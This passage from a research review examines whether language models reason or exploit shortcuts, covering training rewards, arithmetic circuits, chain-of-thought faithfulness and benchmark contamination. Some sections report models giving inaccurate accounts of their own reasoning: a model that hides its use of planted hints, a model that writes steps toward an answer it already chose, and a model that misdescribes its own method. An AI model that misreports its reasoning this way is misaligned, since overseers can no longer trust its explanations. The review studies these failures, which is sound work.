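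*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the prompt brings out useful behaviour, which the random updates sometimes reinforce. Memory of particular test problems can't fully explain the results, because the strings contained no problems.

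Under all these explanations, training can raise a score without teaching the model anything new about mathematics. This affects how we should read other results with Qwen models. Pang and Wang found that their mixed training on digit strings raised Qwen's average on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 39.8%. The largest gain, 15 points, was on AMC problems. Wu and colleagues found that the closely related Qwen2.5-7B could complete a third of AMC problems when given the first 60% of each. On AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B could complete none, Pang and Wang's training raised the number of problems solved from one to three out of 30.

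### Rewarding more than the answer

Alam and Rastogi also tried rewarding the whole solution. One version rewarded only an exact match, and another gave partial credit for a correct beginning. Under the second, if the right rows are 3, 4 and 5, an answer of 3, 4 and 1 gets two thirds of the reward. On scheduling, either version roughly doubled the share of problems on which the most common schedule was exactly right, from 34% to about 72%. On increasing sequences, the share rose from about 8% to 40–42%.

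This simple change produces large gains because a guess that gives the right number rarely gives the right list. But developers can use it only when a program can check the full solution, and it still doesn't ensure a sound method, as the badly sorted lists show.

Rewarding only an intermediate step, the sorting in the scheduling problems, worked much worse. Accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model gave the complete sorted list as its answer without removing the overlapping activities. Combining this reward with rewards for the number and the schedule restored accuracy but did not improve the sorting. Starting with the sorting reward and switching to the answer reward worked only if the switch came early. After 30 updates on sorting alone, the model could no longer improve even on the training problems.

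This result is a reason for caution about process rewards, but it doesn't fully test them, because the reward covered only one step and was the same whether or not the model finished the task. The process reward that helped Zhang and colleagues' model covered every step as well as the answer. A reward for one step seems useful only if the final result also affects the reward.

### Correcting the updates

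*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how each training example affects the model, while keeping the training objective mostly the same. The method looks for examples whose gradient, the change they would make to the model's weights, points in a different direction from the average gradient on a separate validation set. It also looks for examples whose gradient comes mostly from the answer rather than the reasoning before it. It treats both as signs of a shortcut, gives such examples less weight and removes part of their gradients.

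In one task, the model had to decide whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether *a* is at least 5. Across three tasks of this kind, ordinary training scored 19.4% on problems where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, and the new method scored 87.9%. Each half of the method alone scored about 40%.

The experiment differs greatly from the training of a reasoning model. It used a network with 3.2 million parameters and artificial yes-or-no questions, without reinforcement learning. The training labels appear to have followed the shortcut in 70% of examples. If so, most training labels for *a* = 6 and *b* = 1 would be yes, although the right answer is no. A model that learned the shortcut was fitting its labels, whereas in mathematics training the answers are normally correct and the shortcut happens to agree with them.

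The method also relied on 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule, alongside 2,000 training examples. Developers with that many reliable examples could add them to the training data instead, much as McCoy and colleagues did when they retrained BERT on HANS-style sentences. Cao and colleagues compared their method with 11 others, but not with adding the validation examples to the training data.

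## What written reasoning and internal circuits reveal

In most of the evidence so far, researchers infer a model's method from its answers. They can also look for the method more directly, by tracing the calculation inside the network or by testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning the model writes out.

### One subtraction, many rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how four language models do simple arithmetic, without fine-tuning them for it. Its main example is Llama3-8B completing "226 − 68 =". The model reads and writes every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce 158 in one step rather than digit by digit.

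To find which parts of the network matter, the researchers replaced one part's output with its output for a different arithmetic problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much less likely the answer 158 became. This gave them a circuit, a small set of parts that accounts for about 96% of the model's performance on such problems. A few parts copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt. The later layers then work out the answer using only about 200 neurons (single units of the network) per layer, or 1.5% of the total.

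Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, to particular digits or to two equal numbers. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind.

A few such rules together can determine the answer. The first rule in the table comes from a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found, and the other two are invented examples of rule types they describe.

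| Rule about the result | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|
| It is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| It ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| It leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 158 |

Each active neuron in the model adds a little to the scores of certain numbers, and 158 ends up with the highest total, whereas the table rules numbers out one by one. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less.

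Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a robust algorithm and memorised answers. But a heuristic is not necessarily a shortcut. The range rule, for example, is incomplete but true whenever it applies. Enough heuristics together can even give exact answers. The remainders from dividing by 9, 11 and 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 1,286, which covers every number that Llama3-8B writes as one token. Neurons that computed those remainders without error would amount to a procedure for sums with results in that range, but not for sums with larger results.

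The sums Llama got wrong involved more of its rule neurons, on average, than the sums it got right, which is evidence against the idea that it fails when a sum matches too few rules. On the wrong sums, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. Such failures resemble execution errors more than reliance on a misleading cue.

A transformer can also learn a complete method for addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained one to add and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases, in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024). Nobody has verified a general-purpose model in this way. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models reading numbers one digit at a time might not work like Llama.

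### A model's account of its own addition

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found similar rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models at the time. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the network with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. The researchers then graph how the internal features affect one another on a particular prompt. Because the graph describes an approximation of the model, they also have to check it against the original.

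A personal review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature in the addition circuit that works like an entry in a lookup table. It activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The sum of any such pair does end in 5, so this feature could also be part of a sound method.

However, when the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described a different method from the one in the circuit. This may be because a model learns to explain addition from people's explanations, but learns to add by predicting the results of sums. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence of the method it used. But a model that describes its method wrongly may still have used a sound one, just as people can add correctly without being able to say how.

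*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a discussion of the same research, describes a more worrying example. Claude started from the number the calculation should end at and then produced steps that led to it. A reader of those steps could not tell that the answer came first.

### Documents that show a method

Finding a circuit does not show where the model learned it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the source in the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Measuring a document's influence exactly would mean retraining the model without it and comparing the results. That would be far too expensive, so they used a mathematical estimate instead. For each model, they estimated how 5 million documents influenced its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple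 reasoning questions, such as two-step arithmetic and finding the slope of a line.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced the model's answer to one reasoning question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. For questions about slopes, the 100 or so most influential documents often included the method, as a formula or as code.

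This is good evidence that the models did not just retrieve memorised answers to these problems. It is weaker evidence against shortcuts, because the rule a model learns from a document may work only in the usual cases. The researchers also chose types of problem on which the models were at least 80% accurate, so we can't tell from their results what happens on problems that the models find hard.

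The finding may be compatible with the bag of heuristics, because Llama had to answer in a single token, whereas Cohere's models wrote out their steps. For (7 − 4) × 7, the smaller model wrote that 7 − 4 is 3 and then that 3 × 7 is 21. It could be using a general method learned from documents to order the steps, and a collection of rules to work out the result of each one.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests the related idea of training models on procedures before ordinary text. It reports that a short warm-up on abstract, structured data improved later training on language, code and mathematics.

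### Inside models trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers have done much less of this work on models trained by reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys the existing research, but two of the most detailed studies of how a model's internals change during training cover only small models.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and compared its internal states at 13 points in training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. About ten features changed substantially, mainly in the late layers. Training strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, formula markers and breaks between steps, and weakened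 some features for the objects and units in the problem.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the untrained model.

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| After a short run of GRPO | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with the features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |

The share of right answers in any format changed much less, so most of the early gain came from putting answers in a form the automatic checker could read. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, the share of right answers in any format also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%. They found a small set of features the model needed for arithmetic, but adding these to the untrained model recovered little of the improvement. They suggest that reasoning depends on a calculation the model keeps up over many tokens, which a fixed change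 to its internal state can't supply.

Answer format does not explain the gains in the other study. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. After GRPO, the models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up. The untrained models did so in at most 8% of positions when forced to use the same answer format.

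Nagar and Tan then trained probes to read facts about the game from the best model's internal state, scoring them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probes could tell whose turn it was perfectly both before and after training. Scores barely changed for strategic situations, such as having to block (0.861 before training and 0.856 after), and for the symmetry of the board (0.686 before and 0.684 after). Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to make better use of what the prompt already stated, without forming new strategic concepts.

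These probes read the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, so they would miss a strategy that the model worked out in its chain of thought. The symmetry results are also hard to interpret. The models chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only a little more than half the time, but even a perfect player can choose differently when several moves are equally good. On an empty board, for example, all nine moves lead to a draw with perfect play. The best model's scores are better evidence of a narrow skill, because they fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words.

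Another limitation of probes is that they can detect information that doesn't affect what the model does. When Nagar and Tan showed the models boards that can't occur in a real game, the probes distinguished these boards from real ones perfectly, yet the models went on choosing moves as usual. To test whether information has an effect, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes, as Nikankin and colleagues did with "226 − 68 =".

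### Removing steps and planting hints

Researchers can make similar changes to written reasoning. In early tests, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still give the right answer. Suppose a model working on the hall problem has written 4 × 6 = 24, and a researcher changes the 24 to 26. If the model then answers 23 instead of 21, it used the written step. If it still answers 21, it may have ignored the step or silently corrected the mistake.

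Researchers also test for shortcut use by deliberately adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, it has probably used the hint, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions using it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of such cases. A replication, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports 74.8% for the same model.

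A difference this large means that the rate depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Even at the higher rate, the model fails to acknowledge the shortcut in about a quarter of the cases. The test also measures only whether the model reports the shortcut, so a model that writes "the expert says C, so I'll choose C" passes without solving the problem.

Models can give misleading reasons without a planted hint too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue that it is shorter when the question is reversed. Reasoning models did this less than ordinary models, but still did it sometimes.

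Models make some decisions before they write anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues used probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool, sometimes before its first token of reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal state toward the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The model then often justified the new decision in its chain of thought. But whether to use a tool is a simple choice, which a model might well be able to make correctly without written reasoning.

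### Easy questions and hard ones

How much written reasoning matters seems to depend on how hard the problem is for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They stopped each chain of thought at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They used a probe to read the model's internal states, made the model answer immediately, and had a second language model look for an answer in the text so far.

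On MMLU, a broad set of questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, well before the second model could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference in the rate of improvement between the probe and the text, where 0 means both improved at the same rate.

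| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the hard questions, the difference almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 but only halved for GPT-OSS, where the pattern is less clear. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, which also suggests the later reasoning mattered more on the hard questions.

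Model size had a similar effect. A probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to MMLU questions early in its reasoning, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions, probe accuracy began near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. The smaller model needed to reason through questions that the larger one could answer from memory.

A model that remembers a fact doesn't need to derive it, so an early answer is not by itself a sign of a shortcut. Written steps are more likely to affect the answer on problems that a transformer can't finish in one pass. But Boppana and colleagues measured when the answer became predictable, which doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

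### Training on meaningless steps

If a chain of thought works because its steps describe a method, training a model on irrelevant steps should ruin its performance. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. Each example included a trace of A\* followed by a path to the goal. A\* is a standard search method that explores the most promising squares first. The trace listed every square the search considered, so a program could check each step.

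For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each correct path was paired with a trace of the search of a different maze. The table gives the share of valid paths on new mazes like those used in training and on caves generated by a random walk, which neither training set included.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Same kind of maze | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
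| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did at least as well as the others on these mazes and often much better. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model, Qwen3-8B, gave broadly similar results. This is the clearest evidence that a good solution can come with a false account of it. But the caves are a limited test of generalisation. They may be easier for the model trained on random walls and correct traces, since it also did better on them than on the kind of maze it was trained on. A path counted as valid even if it was not the shortest.

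The content of a trace can still matter. When the researchers swapped only a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share grew. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. When models trained on correct traces solved familiar mazes, they usually produced valid traces too, 97.7% of the time for mazes without loops.

That link weakened on harder mazes. In a separate run, 87.9% of correct solutions had valid traces when the search took 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, but only 51.8% did when it took 4,000 to 4,500. At a constant error rate, the extra length would have lowered that share only to about 78%, so the model must also have made errors more often on longer searches.

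*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues on such grounds that people should not read these tokens as a record of thought. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that the tokens store the state of a calculation in a form that may differ from their English meaning. This could explain why an odd-looking chain of thought still helps, but it fits the swapped traces less well. A model that has learned to write traces unrelated to the maze can't store much about the maze in its choice of words. It may instead use the extra tokens to do more internal calculation.

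Reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the link between trace and solution. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to the model trained on mazes with random walls and correct traces. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, traces remained mostly valid. Studies that identify a model's method by reading its solutions, as Ran-Milo and colleagues did with chains of equations, therefore also need to check that the written steps affect the answer, for example by changing a value partway through the chain and seeing whether the final value changes to match.

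## Why a truly unfamiliar test is hard to build

A problem is "out-of-distribution" only relative to a particular set of training data, so the same problem can be new to one model and routine for another. Valmeekam and colleagues could be certain that caves were new to their maze models because they had generated all the training mazes themselves. But the companies behind the leading models keep their training data secret, and the datasets are enormous. Some training runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens, which would take someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break about 190,000 years to read.

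Even with full access to the training data, researchers would still have to decide how similar a training problem must be to a test problem before the test problem stops counting as new.

### Paraphrases and translations

Developers usually look for contamination by matching strings. One common filter removes training text that shares 13 consecutive words with a test problem. It would miss this version of the hall problem: "An auditorium has four rows of half a dozen chairs. All but three are taken. How many people are seated?"

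String matching can miss test problems in training data if they have been reworded or translated. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test problems matched GPT-4, then a leading model, on three popular benchmarks. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), four open models did better on the English version of MMLU after training on Arabic versions of benchmark questions. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) had earlier used the same approach with several languages. String matching can also wrongly flag text, since two different multiple-choice questions may offer the same options.

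Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough search so far in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates. A training problem is a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They converted all the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data into vectors that represent meaning, picked out the closest matches to each test problem, and had a language model judge whether these were semantic duplicates.

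Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and hardly any of the others. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that accepts near matches, also flagged benchmark problems that an exact search had missed.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will include programs that do this. The definition also counts more general problems that include the test problem as a special case, so a model that had learned the full procedure from its training data would count as contaminated too. The CodeForces figure is more worrying because contest problems are more specialised.

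### How a private test becomes familiar

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how training on duplicates of some benchmark problems affects scores on problems without duplicates. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of the first-half problems paired with worked reasoning from a stronger model, and tested it on the second half.

| Benchmark | Second half, before | After exact copies of the first half | After rewritten versions of the first half |
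|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the second half as on the first. Fine-tuning on texts that were only similar to MuSR problems hardly changed the score. ZebraLogic is a poor test of the effect because Olmo's reinforcement-learning data already contained about half of the ZebraLogic problems word for word. The Olmo team has since corrected this error.

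A smaller dose, 500 rewritten MuSR problems mixed into 10,000 training examples, still raised scores on the second half by 10 to 11 points compared with clean training, in Olmo and two Qwen models. Part of Olmo's gain, though, came from the clean version getting worse. The researchers based the dose on how common MBPP duplicates were in Olmo's data. They found no MuSR duplicates there, so the dose may be unrealistically high for benchmarks like MuSR.

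They call such gains shallow because scores on a related test, TrueDetective, did not improve. This is weak evidence, because Olmo scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout, and the gains on MBPP did carry over to another programming test. Olmo may have learned a sound method for problems like MuSR's. Either way, the second half was no longer unfamiliar. A company can therefore make a benchmark's private examples familiar to its model without seeing them, by training on synthetic problems modelled on the public ones.

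### Problems newer than the model

The simplest protection is to use problems that appeared after the model's training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 contest problems from May 2023 to May 2024 and recorded the date of each. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Several other models showed no sharp change over the same period, so the later problems were probably not much harder. DeepSeek's models also did about equally well on old and new problems from another site, AtCoder. Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that the training data included LeetCode problems.

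But a new contest can contain old problems. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, searched the web for the 30 AIME 2025 problems and found eight in a similar form, as well as one from another competition, HMMT. Most were easier problems, and the researchers judged that they did not affect the overall results. Scores can also drop after a model's training cutoff because its knowledge is outdated. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoff, but medical knowledge changes, so contamination may not be the only cause.

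Steady scores before and after a model's training cutoff don't prove that a test is clean either. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average did about two points better. When the models instead had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, most did better on the older papers, though sometimes by less than one point. The drop on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems, even though the solutions stayed the same.

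The likely explanation is that rewriting keeps a model from recognising the text. If so, a rewritten test may measure reasoning fairly even when the original was in the training data. But contamination cannot explain why models did better on the newer questions. Those questions may have been slightly easier, which could have hidden a small drop in scores.

### Matched, generated and private sets

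Another design is to write new problems that match an old test as closely as possible. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the school-level test on which GSM-Symbolic is based. People wrote the new set, GSM1k, without help from language models. When other people were asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K or 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set was probably no harder.

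The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k's 1,205 problems than on GSM8K. An earlier version of the paper put the largest drop at 13%, but the version published at NeurIPS also gives 8%. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test.

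GSM1k is a good check for memorised answers but a poor one for shortcuts. Its problems were written to resemble those in GSM8K, so a cue that works on the old problems probably works on the new ones too.

Generated variants have a similar weakness. Changing the numbers in a problem, as *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) describes for competition mathematics, makes a memorised answer useless. But Balunovic and colleagues point out that the variants require the same reasoning as the original, so a model could still solve them with a memorised method.

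Private test sets keep problems off the web, but perhaps not for long. *Putnam-AXIOM* says it is unrealistic to expect unpublished problems to remain inaccessible. Testing a commercial model usually means sending its maker the questions, so some GSM1k problems were held back in case the rest leaked. Outsiders also cannot check a private test for mistakes, and Balunovic and colleagues object that some creators have given access only to certain organisations.

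A designer can also invent rules that no document describes, as in the ARC-AGI puzzles or the factory format that Sun and colleagues created for DELTA. This excludes memorised answers and many memorised methods. But rules that people can understand tend to have familiar parts, such as counting or symmetry. Once the format is public, a developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles for training.

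### Making a model forget

Researchers can try to remove knowledge from a model instead of finding a problem that is absent from its training data. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one famous algorithm at a time from models, then tested whether the models could reinvent it. The 20 algorithms included Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network.

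To remove an algorithm from a model, the researchers used GRPO to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the model programming problems with a time limit meant to rule out slower methods. The model could run code, get feedback on failed solutions and try again. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each hint level.

| Model | Recovered without a hint | With a general hint | With step-by-step instructions |
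|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model without a hint. Before the forgetting step, the two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma, could solve problems for nearly all 20.

The removal is imperfect because training a model not to mention an algorithm may not erase its knowledge of it. All three models still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in 18% to 28% of checks, more often than for any other algorithm. Gemma then "reinvented" it in 88% of its trials, but may have been recalling it in some of them. Partly for this reason, Zhao, Luo and colleagues treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent.

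But forgetting can also damage other abilities, which would make the success rate too low. Gemma's score on AIME 2025 fell from 82% to 53% after it forgot the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assigning workers to jobs, and to 46% after it forgot how to reverse the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in some file compression. Gemma recovered neither algorithm without step-by-step instructions. Its success with the instructions shows that it could still write the programs, but the instructions also supplied the ideas that forgetting may have damaged.

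The researchers also tried a milder intervention on four reasoning models, two of them with about 30 billion parameters. They blocked the models from writing the algorithm's name but left the weights unchanged. Success rates fell by an average of 23 points, which suggests that the name helps a model retrieve the method. The models still solved problems for 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, down from 98.8%.

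A more reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model is to train it only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, and warns that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not work reliably. Researchers could ask a model like Talkie to invent something from the 1950s, but Talkie was trained on less than 1% as much text as the largest Llama 4 runs, so a failure might only mean that it is a weak model.

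Later knowledge can also leak into old text, for instance through software that misreads a scanned page and fills in modern facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 historical events, some of them after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured how well a model of classical Chinese predicted accounts of successive years. Accounts of later years were harder to predict, but this was also true for models whose training text did not stop at 1840, so the measure could not confirm the cutoff on its own.

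### Harder problems, faulty problems and human scores

New problems are often also harder. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data. The models that had to reinvent algorithms recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low difficulty ratings and none of the six with higher ratings. In both cases, difficulty alone could explain a low score on unfamiliar problems.

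*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a reasoning model solved 58.5% of older AIME problems but 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025, which postdate its training data. The model reached a final answer on only 11 of those 30, and all 11 answers were correct. The paper therefore attributes the lower score to harder or less familiar problems, not to the loss of an advantage from memorisation.

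The paper also reports that the model's unfinished attempts were right 6.6% of the time on old problems and never on new ones, and presents this as a sign of partial memorisation. But the model left only 19 attempts unfinished on the new problems, and even if the true rate were still 6.6%, there would be about a 27% chance that all 19 would be wrong.

Comparing problems of similar difficulty can change the result. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings, found no consistent advantage for older findings once it compared findings of similar difficulty. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), three models did better on older problems overall, but the pattern was mixed or reversed in some competitions.

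Balunovic and colleagues used human results to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. If the same percentile of human participants scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, the 2025 competition was probably harder, and a model's score should fall by a similar amount. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from the human results, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

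Faulty problems can also lower a model's score. For GSM1k, a second person solved each of the 2,108 original problems without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded about a third of the problems at this stage, even though the problems needed only school arithmetic. Some disagreements between the two answers were probably the second person's mistakes, but without this check a model could have lost marks for correct answers.

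Automatic checkers have faults too. *Concise-9B* (2026) ran a checker on the official answers to 8,983 of its own test problems, and the checker rejected 150, mostly because the answer text was badly formatted. It still accepted the correct option letter on those problems, but a stricter checker would not have.

Such faults matter more as models improve. If 3% of a test's problems have a wrong official answer, those problems account for only a small share of the failures of a model that scores 60%, but they may account for three fifths of the apparent failures of a model that scores 95%.

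Human scores on the same problems help distinguish a shortcut from a difficulty anyone would have. Few programmers would invent Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices unaided, so a model's failure to do so is not evidence of a shortcut. The evidence for a shortcut is much stronger if skilled people solve both versions of a problem equally well and a model solves only the familiar one.

### Measuring distance from the training data

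A good measure of how far a problem is from the training data would make these judgements easier. The similarity score that Spiesberger and colleagues used is useful for finding duplicates. Among its closest matches, 60% to 85% of the pairs scoring above 0.8 were duplicates, while almost none of the lowest-scoring pairs were. But training on similar texts that were not duplicates barely improved accuracy, and lowered it on ZebraLogic, so the score doesn't capture what makes a training example useful.

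Other researchers have counted how often each test problem appears in the training data and compared this with accuracy. This comes closer to predicting individual errors, but easier problems are also more common, so difficulty alone could explain a correlation. In the GSM1k study, the probability that a model assigned to a test's text helped predict which models would have larger gaps, but not which problems they would get wrong.

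McCoy and colleagues used the likelihood of the answer for their ciphers. This measure avoids the problem of difficulty, but it predicts only one kind of error and doesn't show how far a problem is from everything in the training data.

### What a test for shortcuts needs

Researchers can test for a shortcut without proving that a problem is entirely new. The test only has to show whether the model used the shortcut or the procedure, and rule out the other likely causes of failure.

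Suppose researchers suspect that a model solves hall problems with the order rule (multiply the first two numbers, then subtract the third). They write 200 problems in the usual order and 200 that mention the empty seats first ("3 seats are empty in a hall with 4 rows of 6"). The results in this table are invented.

| Requirement | What it helps exclude | In the hall test |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut and the procedure give different answers | A vague claim that could fit any error | With the empty seats first, the order rule gives 6 and the procedure gives 21 |
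| Both versions need the same steps | Extra difficulty | Only the order of the numbers changes |
| The problems are new | Memorised answers | A program picks new numbers for each problem |
| The model does well when the cue works | A missing skill | It solves 196 of 200 in the usual order |
| Wrong answers match the shortcut's and recur | Execution slips | It gets 60 of 200 wrong in the other order, and 51 of those match the order rule on nearly every attempt |
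| Independent solvers agree on the answer | Faulty problems | Two people who have not seen the official answers agree on all 400 |
| People do equally well on both versions | A natural misreading | People score 97% and 96% |

For a hall with *r* rows of *s* seats and *e* empty seats, the procedure gives *rs* − *e*. If the text mentions the empty seats first, the order rule gives *er* − *s*. The two are equal only when *e* = *s*, so to meet the first requirement, the researchers must leave out halls where the number of empty seats equals the number of seats in a row. They should also avoid numbers that make the order rule's answer negative, since a model might reject such an answer and try another method.

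This result would be good evidence that the model uses the order rule on about a quarter of the reordered problems. If the 60 wrong answers were scattered among numbers such as 20, 23 and 24, the researchers would have to look for another explanation, even though the overall score would be the same. The researchers could meet all the requirements without access to the model's training data. They would need that data, or a model they had trained themselves, only to find out where the rule came from.

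## How the strongest models do on newly made problems

The main set of problems with newly invented rules is the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of work the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can learn any skill a person can. A foundation called ARC Prize runs the series, which is now in its third version.

### From grids to games

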